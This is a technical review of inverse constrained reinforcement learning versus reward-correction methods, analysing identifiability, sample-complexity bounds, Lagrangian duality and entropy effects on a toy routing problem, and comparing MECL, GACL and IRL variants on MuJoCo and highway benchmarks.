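The two lemmas restrict costs in a way that they do not restrict corrections, which weakens the apparent conclusion that only costs identify what the expert was avoiding. Forbidding the third route would leave the detour optimal, so a cost there is consistent with the expert's behaviour. Yue, Li and Liu exclude that cost by definition, because they keep only the cost functions that single out as few actions as possible. They state in their proof that without this requirement any cost on a lower-reward action would leave the expert optimal. The definition of a valid cost in the 2025 paper omits the requirement, although the lemma depends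 on it. Lemma 4.1 places no similar requirement on corrections. If it also kept only the corrections that change as few rewards as possible, the third route's correction would have to be zero as well.

A drawback of minimality is that Lemma 4.3 requires the third route's cost to be zero even if that route really is forbidden. Yue, Li and Liu observed this in two of their four gridworlds, where the learned constraints only partly matched the true ones because the remaining constraints made no difference to the expert's best path. A zero cost under Lemma 4.3 therefore means only that the demonstrations give no reason to think an action unsafe.

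Ties are also awkward. If a fourth route were worth exactly 9, its advantage and cost would both be zero. Yet Yue, Li and Liu suggest in their informal explanation that an expert who avoids an equally good route must be obeying a constraint, when the expert might just have picked the other one.

Finally, Lemma 4.3 assumes either a hard constraint or an expert who never randomises. Suppose the budget is 0.2 and the expert takes the shortcut on one trip in five. The shortcut costs 1 and the detour costs 0, so the expert's average cost is 0.2. Neither action has a cost of 0.2, so even the true cost function would fail the first condition. Assuming a deterministic expert avoids this failure, but no deterministic policy is optimal in the toy problem with that budget.

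### Cancelling the reward

The last row of the table is the most extreme example of how uninformative a valid correction can be. It subtracts each route's entire reward, so Δr = −r. Every route is then worth zero and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Scobee and Sastry gave this all-zero reward as the extreme case for IRL, but here it arises even though the algorithm knows the true reward.

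The correction −r is also valid whatever the expert does, even if the expert always took the shortcut or always took the third route, so it contains no information about the expert. Under Lemma 4.3, no single cost function is valid for two of these experts. If the expert took the shortcut, every cost would have to be zero. If the expert took the third route, both the shortcut and the detour would need positive costs.

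Yue and colleagues derive a formula for every valid correction, which shows how −r gets into the set. After combining two of its terms into one, the formula is

$$\Delta r(s,a)=-\,r(s,a)\;-\;\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(a\mid s)=0]\;+\;W(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')\mid s,a],$$

where ζ is any non-negative function, W is any function of the state, and s′ is the next state. The first term cancels the known reward. The second penalises actions that the expert does not take. The terms with W move reward between earlier and later steps, which does not change which policies are optimal. Setting ζ and W to zero leaves −r.

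Adding r to both sides gives the corrected reward r + Δr, and r disappears from the right-hand side. The corrected rewards are therefore exactly the rewards that full IRL would accept without knowing r. This is surprising because Yue and colleagues criticise full IRL for having no way to use the known reward. Knowing r shifts the set of valid corrections but does not shrink it. The known reward narrows the answer only if the algorithm has a rule for choosing among corrections, such as preferring small ones.

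Practical algorithms do have such rules. Hugessen and colleagues keep the learned cost close to non-negative and penalise its square on the expert's data. Cancelling the reward in the toy problem would put a cost of 9 on the expert's route and incur this penalty, whereas a cost of 1.2 on the shortcut alone makes the expert optimal without incurring it. The penalty therefore rules out −r, and keeping the cost close to non-negative rules out large bonuses for the third route.

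It does not rule out the unnecessary penalty in the third row of the table, because it applies only to the expert's data. With a cost of 1.2 on the shortcut and the standard weight of 1 on the entropy bonus, the learner would take the third route about 1% of the time. The expert never takes that route, so the cost update would keep raising the cost there. Preventing this would require a further penalty on costs away from the expert's path, like the one Anwar and colleagues use.

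### The data each method needs

The second part of the case concerns how much data it takes to learn each set. Yue and colleagues consider problems with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|. For any state and action it chooses, the algorithm receives a sampled next state and a sample of the expert's action in the chosen state. It samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, and works out which corrections or costs would be valid if those estimates were exact.

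They measure the error with the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. It is small only if every true answer is close to an estimated one and every estimated answer is close to a true one.

Theorem 4.2 bounds the number of samples that suffice for corrections, and Theorem 4.5, which again comes from Yue, Li and Liu, does the same for costs:

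$$n_{\text{correction}}\le\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^{2}R_{\max}^{2}\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^{4}\varepsilon^{2}}\right),\qquad n_{\text{cost}}\le\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\gamma^{2}\sigma^{2}\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^{6}\varepsilon^{2}}\right).$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, ε is the target accuracy, σ does not depend on the number of samples, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. Apart from σ and the other constants, the bound for costs is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.7, which Yue and colleagues use in their gridworlds, the factor is 1/0.3², or about 11. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for simulated robots, it is 1/0.01², or 10,000. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, the factor grows with the square of the planning horizon.

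Yue and colleagues attribute the gap to the advantage function, which an algorithm has to estimate before it can tell which actions need a cost. The powers of 1 − γ come from the following steps:

1. For a correction, the proof looks for a close match in the estimated set. It is free to keep the same future values as in the true problem, so an error in the transition probabilities enters only through a single step. The future values can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), so after N samples of each pair, the error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) divided by √N.
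2. For a cost, the algorithm also needs the advantage of each action under the known reward. The advantage depends on where the agent goes at every later step, so errors in the transition probabilities accumulate. This contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).
3. Both methods multiply their error by a further 1/(1 − γ) to allow for its effect on long-run totals. The total is then proportional to 1/(1 − γ)² for corrections and 1/(1 − γ)³ for costs, each divided by √N.
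4. Setting the total equal to ε and solving for N squares these factors, which gives the fourth and sixth powers.

The ratio of the bounds also depends on σ, so it is not exactly 1/(1 − γ)². σ is proportional to the largest allowed cost and grows as the smallest non-zero advantage shrinks. In the toy problem, that advantage is 1. If the shortcut were worth 9.1 instead of 10, the advantage would be 0.1, and the bound for costs would be about 100 times larger. The action with the smallest non-zero advantage doesn't have to be forbidden. At the grid cell described above, it is walking into the wall.

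Small advantages matter because the sign of the advantage determines whether an action needs a cost. Suppose the detour is worth 9 and the shortcut 9.1, but slightly wrong transition probabilities lead the algorithm to estimate the shortcut's value as 8.9. The valid corrections on the shortcut change from "−0.1 or lower" to "+0.1 or lower", a shift of only 0.2. The valid costs change completely, because the shortcut's estimated value is now below the detour's, so it must have no cost. If the largest allowed cost is 1, the distance between the true and estimated sets of valid costs is 1.

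### How much the bounds prove

Both results are upper bounds, which give a number of samples that is always enough. Proving that costs take more data to learn would also require a lower bound, a number of samples below which every method fails on some problem. Yue, Li and Liu leave lower bounds to future work, so the larger upper bound might reflect a looser proof rather than a harder problem.

The proof seems loose for hard constraints. Every valid hard cost is the advantage multiplied by some non-negative weight. To find a close match in the estimated set, the proof keeps this weight the same and multiplies it by the estimated advantage, so any error in the advantage becomes an error in the cost. But the weight can be any non-negative number, so if the estimated advantage has the right sign, one can choose a different weight that reproduces the original cost exactly.

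In the toy problem, the corrections can even be harder to learn than the costs. Suppose the shortcut is worth 10 and the algorithm estimates its value as 9.8. The estimated set of corrections now includes −0.8, which is 0.2 away from the nearest valid one, but the estimated set of costs is exactly right because the shortcut still has a positive advantage. The algorithm has to estimate the gap between the two routes to within 0.01 to get the corrections right to within 0.01, but only to within 1 to get the costs exactly right. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, the corrections would need about 10,000 times as much data. The corrections are harder to learn when the alternatives are clearly different and the required accuracy is high, while the costs are harder when an alternative is almost as good as the expert's choice.

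Using the same accuracy ε for corrections and costs is also arbitrary, because corrections are measured in units of reward and costs in units of cost. Doubling every cost leaves a hard constraint unchanged, but it doubles the largest allowed cost and so makes the bound four times larger at the same ε. The powers of 1 − γ are more informative than any single ratio, because they describe how each bound grows as the horizon gets longer.

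The bound for costs also depends on how the algorithm collects data. Sampling every state and action equally often wastes samples if most states and actions are irrelevant to any good policy. Yue, Li and Liu propose an exploration method that considers only policies that could still be optimal. It needed the fewest samples of the six exploration strategies they compared.

Most importantly, practical algorithms do not compute these sets. The methods of Hugessen and colleagues and of Anwar and colleagues each search for one good answer, using a regulariser to choose among the candidates. Such a method can return a penalty of 1.2 on the shortcut without learning the whole set of valid corrections. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about how fast neural network methods train, although Yue and colleagues also found in experiments that corrections were faster to learn.

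The claim that corrections identify constraints less well is also much weaker when both methods follow the same rules. Suppose a correction can only add penalties, cannot change rewards on the expert's route, and must change as few rewards as possible. In the toy problem, a valid correction is then a penalty of 1 or more on the shortcut, and a valid hard cost is any positive amount on the shortcut. Both identify the same route. Any of these penalties would also be a valid hard cost, which supports Hugessen and colleagues' argument that a learned penalty can be reused as a constraint.

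Regularisation cannot remove the need for a minimum penalty. Assigning a value of 0.5 to the shortcut is enough to forbid it under a hard constraint, but subtracting 0.5 from its reward is too small a correction. The minimum is 1 because that is the shortcut's advantage under the original reward and dynamics. If either changes, the advantage can change too, and a penalty that was large enough may no longer be. Yue and colleagues' theorems about transfer depend on this possibility.

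## The assumptions the equivalence proof depends on

By Theorem 4.1 of Hugessen and colleagues, an algorithm can drop the multiplier without changing the optimal value of the game for certain classes of cost functions. An equal value does not guarantee the same policy or an equally informative cost. The toy problem is small enough to check each condition by hand. Its calculations, and any argument below without a named author, do not come from the papers.

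### Costs with a ceiling

Part one of the theorem requires a class of costs that is closed under scaling, which rules out a network with outputs between 0 and 1, like the one in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the shortcut is worth 12 instead of 10. The largest possible penalty reduces it to 11, which is still 2 more than the detour, so the two-level game has a value of −2. With a multiplier of 3, the same cost reduces the shortcut to 9, so the expert's choice is optimal and the three-level game has a value of 0.

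A ceiling of 20 fails in the same way when the shortcut is worth more. If the shortcut were worth 30, the largest penalty would leave it at 10, and a multiplier of 1.05 would close the remaining gap.

However, Yue and colleagues require only that the optimal λc fit within the range of the correction, so the reduction doesn't need a full cone. In the original toy problem, any penalty of 1 or more works, so a ceiling of 20 is harmless. The advantage of a cone is that nobody has to know the penalty's size in advance.

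With the rescaled rewards of Hugessen and colleagues, the penalties needed to deter violations should stay below 20 if the agent is penalized for as long as it benefits from the violation. Most of their simulated tasks meet this condition because the constraint limits the robot's position. Rescaling could fail if one violation has lasting benefits. Suppose a single forbidden step raises the rescaled reward by 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those increases are worth 0.99/0.01 = 99 in total, which a one-time penalty of 20 cannot offset.

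A ceiling on the reward also seems to have mattered in an experiment in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023). The paper studies the reverse of ICRL, where the constraint is known and the reward is unknown. An ordinary IRL algorithm that ignores the constraint then has to fit both with a single reward function. On a grid of 36 cells, the expert received a reward of 0.5 in each of two cells and could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted regions. Ordinary IRL recovered the expert's policy poorly when the absolute values of the learned reward could add up to at most 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour think this was probably because no reward in the allowed class made the expert optimal. The true reward already adds up to 1, which leaves no room for a penalty on the restricted regions.

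The choice of features mattered even without this limit. With a separate value for every cell, ordinary IRL came within 0.009 of the expert's occupancy measure, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. With values for only the 20 boundary cells, the error was 0.095.

Without the ceiling, Kim and colleagues' performance guarantee no longer applies, because it requires a limit on how much the cost player can gain or lose in one round, and a cone has no such limit. If the learner takes the shortcut 1% more often than the expert, a cost of 1 at X produces a gap of 0.01, and a cost of a million produces a gap of 10,000. In the three-level game, the cost can stay bounded because the multiplier sets the scale.

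### The known reward can drop out

Part two of the theorem equates ICRL with IRL over the shifted class F − r. It assumes that F is a vector space containing both the costs and the known reward r. Shifting a vector space by one of its own members doesn't change it, so the IRL game over F − r is the same as the game over F and doesn't depend on the known reward. In the toy problem, an unrestricted cost function is any list of three numbers, one for each route, and subtracting the rewards (10, 9, 5) from every such list gives the same set of lists.

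This makes part two easy to prove, but also less informative than it looks. The learner can guarantee a gap of zero by copying the expert, whatever the cost is, and the cost player can guarantee the same by choosing c = r, which cancels the reward and makes every policy equally good. Both strategies work regardless of who moves first, so both games have a value of zero. The argument works because the class contains c = r, the least informative valid answer, and it doesn't need Sion's theorem, convexity or compactness.

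The short proof is useful because the published one contains a mistake. To apply Sion's theorem, Hugessen and colleagues need the set Ψ of achievable feature totals to be convex. They argue that the total for each feature ranges over a convex set, and then treat Ψ as the product of these sets. In the toy problem, the probabilities of taking the shortcut and the detour can each be anything from 0 to 1. The product therefore includes totals that would require a policy to take both routes with probability 1, which is impossible.

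The conclusion is still correct if the learner can use any randomised policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use the known result that occupancy measures form a convex and compact set. Feature totals are a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the set of feature totals, Ψ, is also convex and compact.

Part two also leaves the cost function almost undetermined. Once the learner copies the expert, every cost gives a gap of zero, so the detour combined with no cost attains the optimal value of the IRL game, even though an agent trained with no cost would take the shortcut. For the cost to be useful, the learner's policy must also be optimal for r − c. The algorithm of Hugessen and colleagues approximately satisfies this condition because it keeps training the policy on the current cost. Part one doesn't have this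 problem, because the cost player moves first and the learner responds.

### Room to beat the expert

Hugessen and colleagues want to learn constraints from existing controllers, such as those of a power network, and then find a policy that obeys the same constraints but earns more reward. Whether this is possible depends on the class of costs.

Suppose the expert takes the detour on 80% of trips and carelessly takes the third route on the other 20%. The expert then earns 8.2 on average. A learner that avoided X and otherwise maximised the reward would always take the detour and earn 9.

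| Allowed costs | A cost that makes the game optimal | Learner's policy | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a penalty at X | 1.2 at X | Always the detour | 9 |
| Any non-negative costs | 6 on the shortcut, 4 on the detour | 80% detour, 20% third route | 8.2 |
| Any costs, including negative ones | 10, 9 and 5, cancelling the reward | 80% detour, 20% third route | 8.2 |

The second row follows from Kim and colleagues' constraint that no cost in the class may be higher for the learner than for the expert. A cost on the shortcut alone limits the learner's use of that route to 0%, a cost on the detour alone limits it to 80%, and a cost on the third route alone limits it to 20%. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, the learner must match the expert exactly.

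The same argument works in any problem with a separate non-negative cost for each state and action. No entry in the learner's occupancy measure can exceed the expert's. Both measures sum to 1, so they must be identical, and the learner earns exactly what the expert earns. (An undiscounted task that ends at the goal is an exception, because the learner can visit some states less often by finishing sooner.)

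Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make a similar point about unrestricted rewards, under which the distance that the IRL game minimises is zero if the occupancy measures match and infinite otherwise. With non-negative costs, ICRL has the same problem as reward correction, with or without a multiplier. Kim and colleagues chose an inequality so that the learner would only have to be at least as safe as the expert, but an unrestricted cost class turns the inequality into an equality, so the costs must be restricted for the learner to be able to do better than the expert.

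Regularisation can provide this restriction. This example uses the squared penalty of Hugessen and colleagues with its standard weight of 0.1, allows only non-negative costs, and assumes that the cost at X is high enough to rule out the shortcut. A cost of x on the detour then gains the cost player 0.2x, because the learner takes the detour 20 percentage points more often than the expert, but it also incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 0.8x² = 0.08x². The best x is 1.25, which reduces the detour's value to 7.75. The learner still prefers the detour to the third route, and earns 9. If the weight were about 0.03 or lower, the cost on the detour would rise to 4, and the detour would no longer be better than the third route.

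### Equal values, different policies

The two-level and three-level games both replace a constrained problem with a penalised one. Paternain and colleagues showed that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original, so the difference between the two values, which they call the duality gap, is zero. Their result requires that some policy stay strictly within the budget, an assumption known as Slater's condition.

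The proof uses the fact that the average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. The best reward under the average of two budgets is therefore at least the average of the best rewards under each, so the best reward is a concave function of the budget. In the toy problem with a cost of 1 at X, the best reward is 9 + δ for any budget δ between 0 and 1. The optimal multiplier is the slope of this function, which is 1.

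With a budget of 0.5, the best policy takes the shortcut on half of all trips and earns 9.5. The Lagrangian gives the same value:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max(10-\lambda,\;9)+0.5\lambda=9.5,\quad\text{at }\lambda=1.$$

But at λ = 1 the shortcut and the detour both have a corrected reward of 9, so every mixture is optimal, including always taking the shortcut, whose cost is twice the budget. Only the shortcut is optimal when λ is below 1, and only the detour when λ is above 1, so no fixed penalty makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one.

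*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in ordinary tasks. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in a third region, R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 is optimal and gives a third of the time in each region.

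The penalised version gives a reward of 1 at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at R0 and too little in at least one region. If either is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the region with the larger multiplier, or can stay in either if the two are equal. The only remaining choice, setting both multipliers to 1, makes the reward the same everywhere and every policy optimal. In general, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of the constrained problem is also optimal for the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but the reverse need not hold.

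ICRL's innermost level also trains a policy on r − λc, so this is not a clear advantage for ICRL. The two methods behave alike during training. If the expert takes the shortcut on half of all trips, the two-level method raises and lowers the cost at X just as the three-level method raises and lowers λ. The penalty oscillates around 1 in both methods, and the policies from all rounds average to the right mixture.

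Once training stops, an agent trained on the final penalty may take the same route every time. Kim and colleagues return a mixture of policies, which would avoid this problem, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging policies is not the same as averaging their networks' weights, and that storing every network is impractical.

Their alternative is to train one policy that takes the current multiplier as an extra input, and to keep updating the multiplier while the agent acts. In the toy problem with a step size of 0.3 and λ = 0.9, the agent first takes the shortcut. Its cost exceeds the budget by 0.5, so λ rises to 1.05. The agent then takes the detour, λ falls back to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. The multiplier records how far the agent is over or under its budget, which a fixed reward correction cannot do. Under standard assumptions, this method satisfies the constraints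 in the long run with probability 1 and earns close to the optimal reward. In a simulation with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement.

### Entropy removes the tie

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a constrained problem and its penalised version have the same optimal policy if Slater's condition holds and the regulariser is strictly convex. Entropy regularisation meets the second requirement. If the regulariser is not strictly convex, they prove only that the constrained optimum is among the optimal policies of the penalised problem.

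In the toy problem with an entropy weight of 1, the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its corrected reward. A penalty of about 0.98 at X gives the shortcut a probability of 50%, the detour 49% and the third route 1%. This is the only optimal policy, and it uses exactly the budget of 0.5. For soft constraints, entropy therefore makes the policies equal, which Theorem 4.1 does not establish.

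In practice, the weight on the entropy bonus still affects how much an error in the learned penalty changes the policy. If the penalty is too small by 0.1, the policy takes the shortcut 52% of the time instead of 50% with a weight of 1, but 73% of the time with a weight of 0.1. Hugessen and colleagues use a version of soft actor-critic that adjusts this weight automatically during training, so the policy's sensitivity to errors in the penalty can change too.

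The proof that the duality gap is zero also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must plan for the worst case because one transition probability is uncertain. The gap is zero if the upper and lower limits on that probability are equal, but can be positive otherwise. The result of Paternain and colleagues therefore does not cover algorithms that must be safe under several possible dynamics.

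### Budgets of zero

Slater's condition always fails for a hard constraint because it requires a policy with an expected cost strictly below zero, and costs are non-negative. Yue and colleagues define their constrained problem to include hard constraints and then cite the zero-gap theorem, which doesn't cover hard constraints.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions and no entropy bonus, the reduction still works. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is optimal for any given reward. Each unsafe policy has a positive cost, so the ratio of its extra reward over the best safe policy to its cost is finite. Any λ above the largest of these ratios makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one. The necessary λ is therefore finite, but it can be very large. In the toy problem the ratio is 1, but if the shortcut passed through X on only one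 trip in a thousand, its expected cost would be 0.001 and λ would have to exceed 1,000.

With continuous actions, a finite penalty may not be enough to enforce a constraint. Suppose the agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, with a reward of √x and a cost of x. A budget of zero requires it to stand still. With a penalty of λ ≥ 0.5 per unit of cost, the best speed is 1/(4λ²). This is 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.0025 at λ = 10, but it is never zero for any finite λ. If the cost were instead 1 at every positive speed, any penalty above 1 would keep the agent still, because it would exceed every possible reward.

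Entropy regularisation causes the same problem even in the finite case, because it gives every action some probability. In the toy problem with an entropy weight of 1, the shares are as follows:

| Penalty at X | Trips through X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 1.2 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.01% |
| Ban | 0% |

Without entropy, a penalty of 1.2 is enough to make the detour optimal, but with entropy the agent still takes the shortcut on nearly half of all trips. Raising the penalty always makes the shortcut a little rarer, so if the expert never visits X, no finite cost there is optimal in either the two-level or the three-level game, although both games approach the same value. With entropy regularisation, the reduction is therefore exact for soft constraints but only approximate for hard ones.

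A small positive budget restores Slater's condition. With entropy and a budget of 0.01, the toy problem needs a multiplier of about 5.6. Paternain and colleagues use a similar tolerance in an experiment where an agent can reach its goal by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one. They require the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the inner problem exactly, the duality gap fell to effectively zero. With a single policy update per round, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero.

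Neural network policies make hard constraints even more difficult. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss from using a network that can approximate any policy to within an error ε. Their bound depends on the multiplier for a problem whose budget is tightened in proportion to ε/(1 − γ). Even with ε as small as 0.001, this ratio is 0.1 when γ = 0.99. A budget of zero cannot be tightened, so the multiplier is infinite and the bound is uninformative. They also caution that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. Such a network could not represent an even split between two very different steering angles, which the optimal policy for a soft constraint might require.

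A reward can enforce a strict limit if the agent's state also records how much of the budget remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds its limit. By contrast, the corrections in Theorem 4.1 are finite and depend only on the original state and action.

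### More than one constraint

If an expert obeys several constraints, the penalised reward contains only their weighted sum, λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + …. If the shortcut is both noisy and dangerous, a learned penalty of 1.2 could be for noise alone, danger alone or any combination of the two. This matters if one of the rules later changes.

For hard constraints, a ban on the summed cost forbids exactly what the separate bans forbid, because costs are non-negative and their sum is zero only if every cost is zero. For soft constraints, merging can lose a requirement. In the example of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the two requirements add up to spending at least two thirds of the time in R1 and R2 combined. An agent can meet this by spending a third of its time at R0, two thirds at R1 and none at R2. This policy spends as much time at R0 as the optimal policy does, but fails the requirement for R2. Even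 an exact constrained solver could return it if given only the merged constraint.

ICRL in its usual form has the same limitation because it also learns a single cost function. Keeping the multiplier would not separate the constraints, since one multiplier can only rescale the whole sum.

Separate multipliers help when several tasks share one cost function. Suppose the shortcut is worth 10 in one task and 12 in another, the detour is worth 9 in both, and both experts take the shortcut on half of all trips. Without entropy, the first task needs a penalty of exactly 1 at X and the second needs exactly 3. No single penalty works for both, but one cost with two multipliers does. Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover this case, because a single cost function cannot incorporate two different multipliers. Kim and colleagues scale their learned cost separately for each task, and give this as a reason why ordinary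 IRL on the pooled demonstrations is insufficient. But if X were strictly forbidden in both tasks, any penalty above 3 would work for both.

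## Performance of reward learners and constraint learners on the same task

Two methods can share an optimum and still differ in how quickly and reliably they reach it. To measure this, researchers train both methods on the same demonstrations in the expert's environment and test the resulting policies there. Hugessen and colleagues say ICRL outperformed IRL in earlier work, but those results were more mixed.

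### The early baselines

Anwar and colleagues compared ICRL with two simpler methods on three tasks. In the first, an agent earns a reward of 3 each time it steps onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. The expert goes around the track as intended, while an unconstrained agent steps back and forth on one tile. The other two tasks use simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They earn reward for the distance they cover in any direction, and moving backwards is easier, but the constraint forbids positions below x = −3.

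Both baselines train a classifier whose output ζ is the probability that a state and action came from the expert. One keeps the Lagrangian and treats 1 − ζ as a cost, as ICRL does. The other, the GAIL baseline, trains the policy on r + log ζ, so it is a form of reward correction.

The GAIL baseline, which has no Lagrange multiplier, matched both ICRL and the expert, while the baseline with a multiplier did much worse. The two baselines learn ζ in a similar way, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of the inner loop. ICRL also has a multiplier, however, so something else must explain why it outperformed the weaker baseline. Anwar and colleagues found that ICRL's success on HalfCheetah depended on two other components. One reweights old trajectories so that the algorithm can reuse them, and the other stops updating the cost once the policy it implies has changed too much.

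The main evidence against simple penalties came from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a larger set of tasks that later studies reused. Five of the tasks put a position limit on a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The other two put a speed limit or a minimum following distance on a car, in 3,041 scenarios built from recordings of highway traffic. Scoring a method requires knowing the true constraint, so Liu and colleagues chose the constraints themselves. They then trained experts with a Lagrangian method that had access to the true cost, and discarded any demonstration that violated the constraint.

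The comparison uses two measures. The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation, and the feasible reward is what the agent collects before its first violation. If a robot earns 1 per step and crosses the limit at step 300 of 1,000, its feasible reward is about 300 and the episode counts as a violation. Neither measure is informative without the other, since a robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero but earns nothing. The violation rate also counts an episode with one step over the limit the same as an episode with 700.

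The benchmark includes both kinds of learner. MECL is a version of Anwar and colleagues' ICRL method, and GACL is a version of their GAIL baseline. These were the average results over 100 test runs:

| Task | Constraint | Feasible reward, GACL | Feasible reward, MECL | Violations, GACL | Violations, MECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | x ≥ −3 | 3,480 | 3,020 | 0% | 40% |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 7,210 | 8,550 | 0% | 0% |
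| Pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 100% | 73% |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 28 | 127 | 0% | 19% |
| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 578 | 64 | 42% | 88% |
| Highway, speed | ≤ 40 m/s | −19.3 | 0.97 | 14% | 31% |
| Highway, distance | ≥ 20 m | −17.0 | 2.15 | 19% | 41% |

GACL earned less reward than MECL on five of the seven tasks, but it violated the constraint less often on five and more often only on the pendulum. Compared with the benchmark's classifier baseline that keeps the Lagrangian, GACL also earned less on five tasks and violated the constraint more often on only one. The penalty's clear advantage in Anwar and colleagues' experiments therefore did not carry over to the benchmark, where the penalty generally made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

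On the highway tasks, GACL had the fewest violations but drove very badly, which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that adding penalties to the reward can produce a much worse policy. However, the fault may lie in GACL's particular penalty. When the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible classifier does no better than chance, so ζ is 0.5 and the agent loses 0.69 of reward at every step. If a crash or a fall ends the episode, this constant loss gives the agent a reason to end it early. A penalty that stays near zero on the expert's behaviour would not have this problem. No experiment has confirmed that this is what happened on the highway tasks.

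### A direct comparison on five robots

Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark's five robot tasks and its demonstrations. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, for 5 million steps per run. A run's final score is its average over the last 50 test episodes. Their own algorithm runs five test episodes after every 5,000 steps, so its score covers the last 1% of training.

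To combine results across tasks, the researchers divided feasible rewards by the expert's return, which gave 25 comparable runs for each method. They summarised these runs with the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target score). They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each statistic by repeatedly resampling the runs.

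They tested two main versions of their method. IRL-Base clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20 and has a single critic. IRL-Plus has the leaky output, the squared penalty on the expert's cost, separate critics and periodic resets. They used Liu and colleagues' code and settings for MECL and GACL.

| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Lower, significantly on three of four statistics |
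| IRL-Base against GACL | No significant difference on any statistic | Generally lower |
| IRL-Plus against MECL | Higher, significantly on all four statistics | Lower, significantly on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Plus against GACL | Higher, significantly on nearly all statistics | Lower, significantly on nearly all statistics |

These are good results for reward correction, but the four statistics summarise the same 25 runs, so they are not independent confirmations.

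The results for single tasks are weaker. On three of the five tasks, at least one alternative to MECL had a clearly higher feasible reward, with a violation rate inside MECL's confidence interval. On the other two tasks, the intervals overlapped on both measures. "At least one" is a lenient standard, because with six alternatives (GACL and five versions of the new method) and only five runs of each, the best one will sometimes look better than MECL by luck.

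### Which changes helped

Replacing the clipped cost with the leaky output and the squared penalty produced most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus. This change significantly raised the feasible reward on every statistic except the median. It also raised the violation rate slightly, but not significantly.

The other two changes mattered much less. Separate critics without resets slightly lowered the feasible reward, and resets without separate critics slightly raised the violation rate, though these effects were mostly not significant. Together, the two changes slightly improved most statistics. They helped more on the pendulum and Half-Cheetah, but the results there varied a lot between seeds. Hugessen and colleagues think the changes work well together because separate critics let them reset the cost critic without resetting the reward critic. They also tried normalising the cost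 network's output, but dropped this because it performed poorly.

The step from IRL-Base replaces the clipped output with a leaky one, adds the squared penalty, and stops rescaling the rewards, all at once. The ablation does not separate these changes, so it does not show that the squared penalty alone produced the main gain.

There is still good reason to think the squared penalty contributes. The cost update compares the expert's average cost per step with the learner's, so adding the same constant to every cost leaves the comparison unchanged. The cost of good behaviour could therefore drift up to, say, 1.5 per step. A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step for walking would then lose 0.5 per step overall, and would do better to fall over at once if falling ends the episode. The squared penalty prevents this by pulling the expert's cost towards zero. The gain was largest on Walker,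 and a fall ends the episode in the standard version of that task. This explanation fits the results, but Hugessen and colleagues did not test it.

### Learning from unsafe demonstrations

Lagrangian methods seemed to have one clear advantage in the benchmark: they coped better with flawed demonstrations. Liu and colleagues made the expert take some random actions on Half-Cheetah, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained a violation. GACL and the classifier baseline deteriorated badly. MECL held up best, although its performance also dropped considerably at 80%.

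Hugessen and colleagues repeated this test with IRL-Plus. It earned a higher feasible reward than MECL at all three levels, but its results varied so much that the difference was significant at only one of them, 20%. Both methods had violation rates near zero. GACL earned no feasible reward at any level. The weakness that Liu and colleagues found therefore seems specific to GACL rather than common to learned penalties in general.

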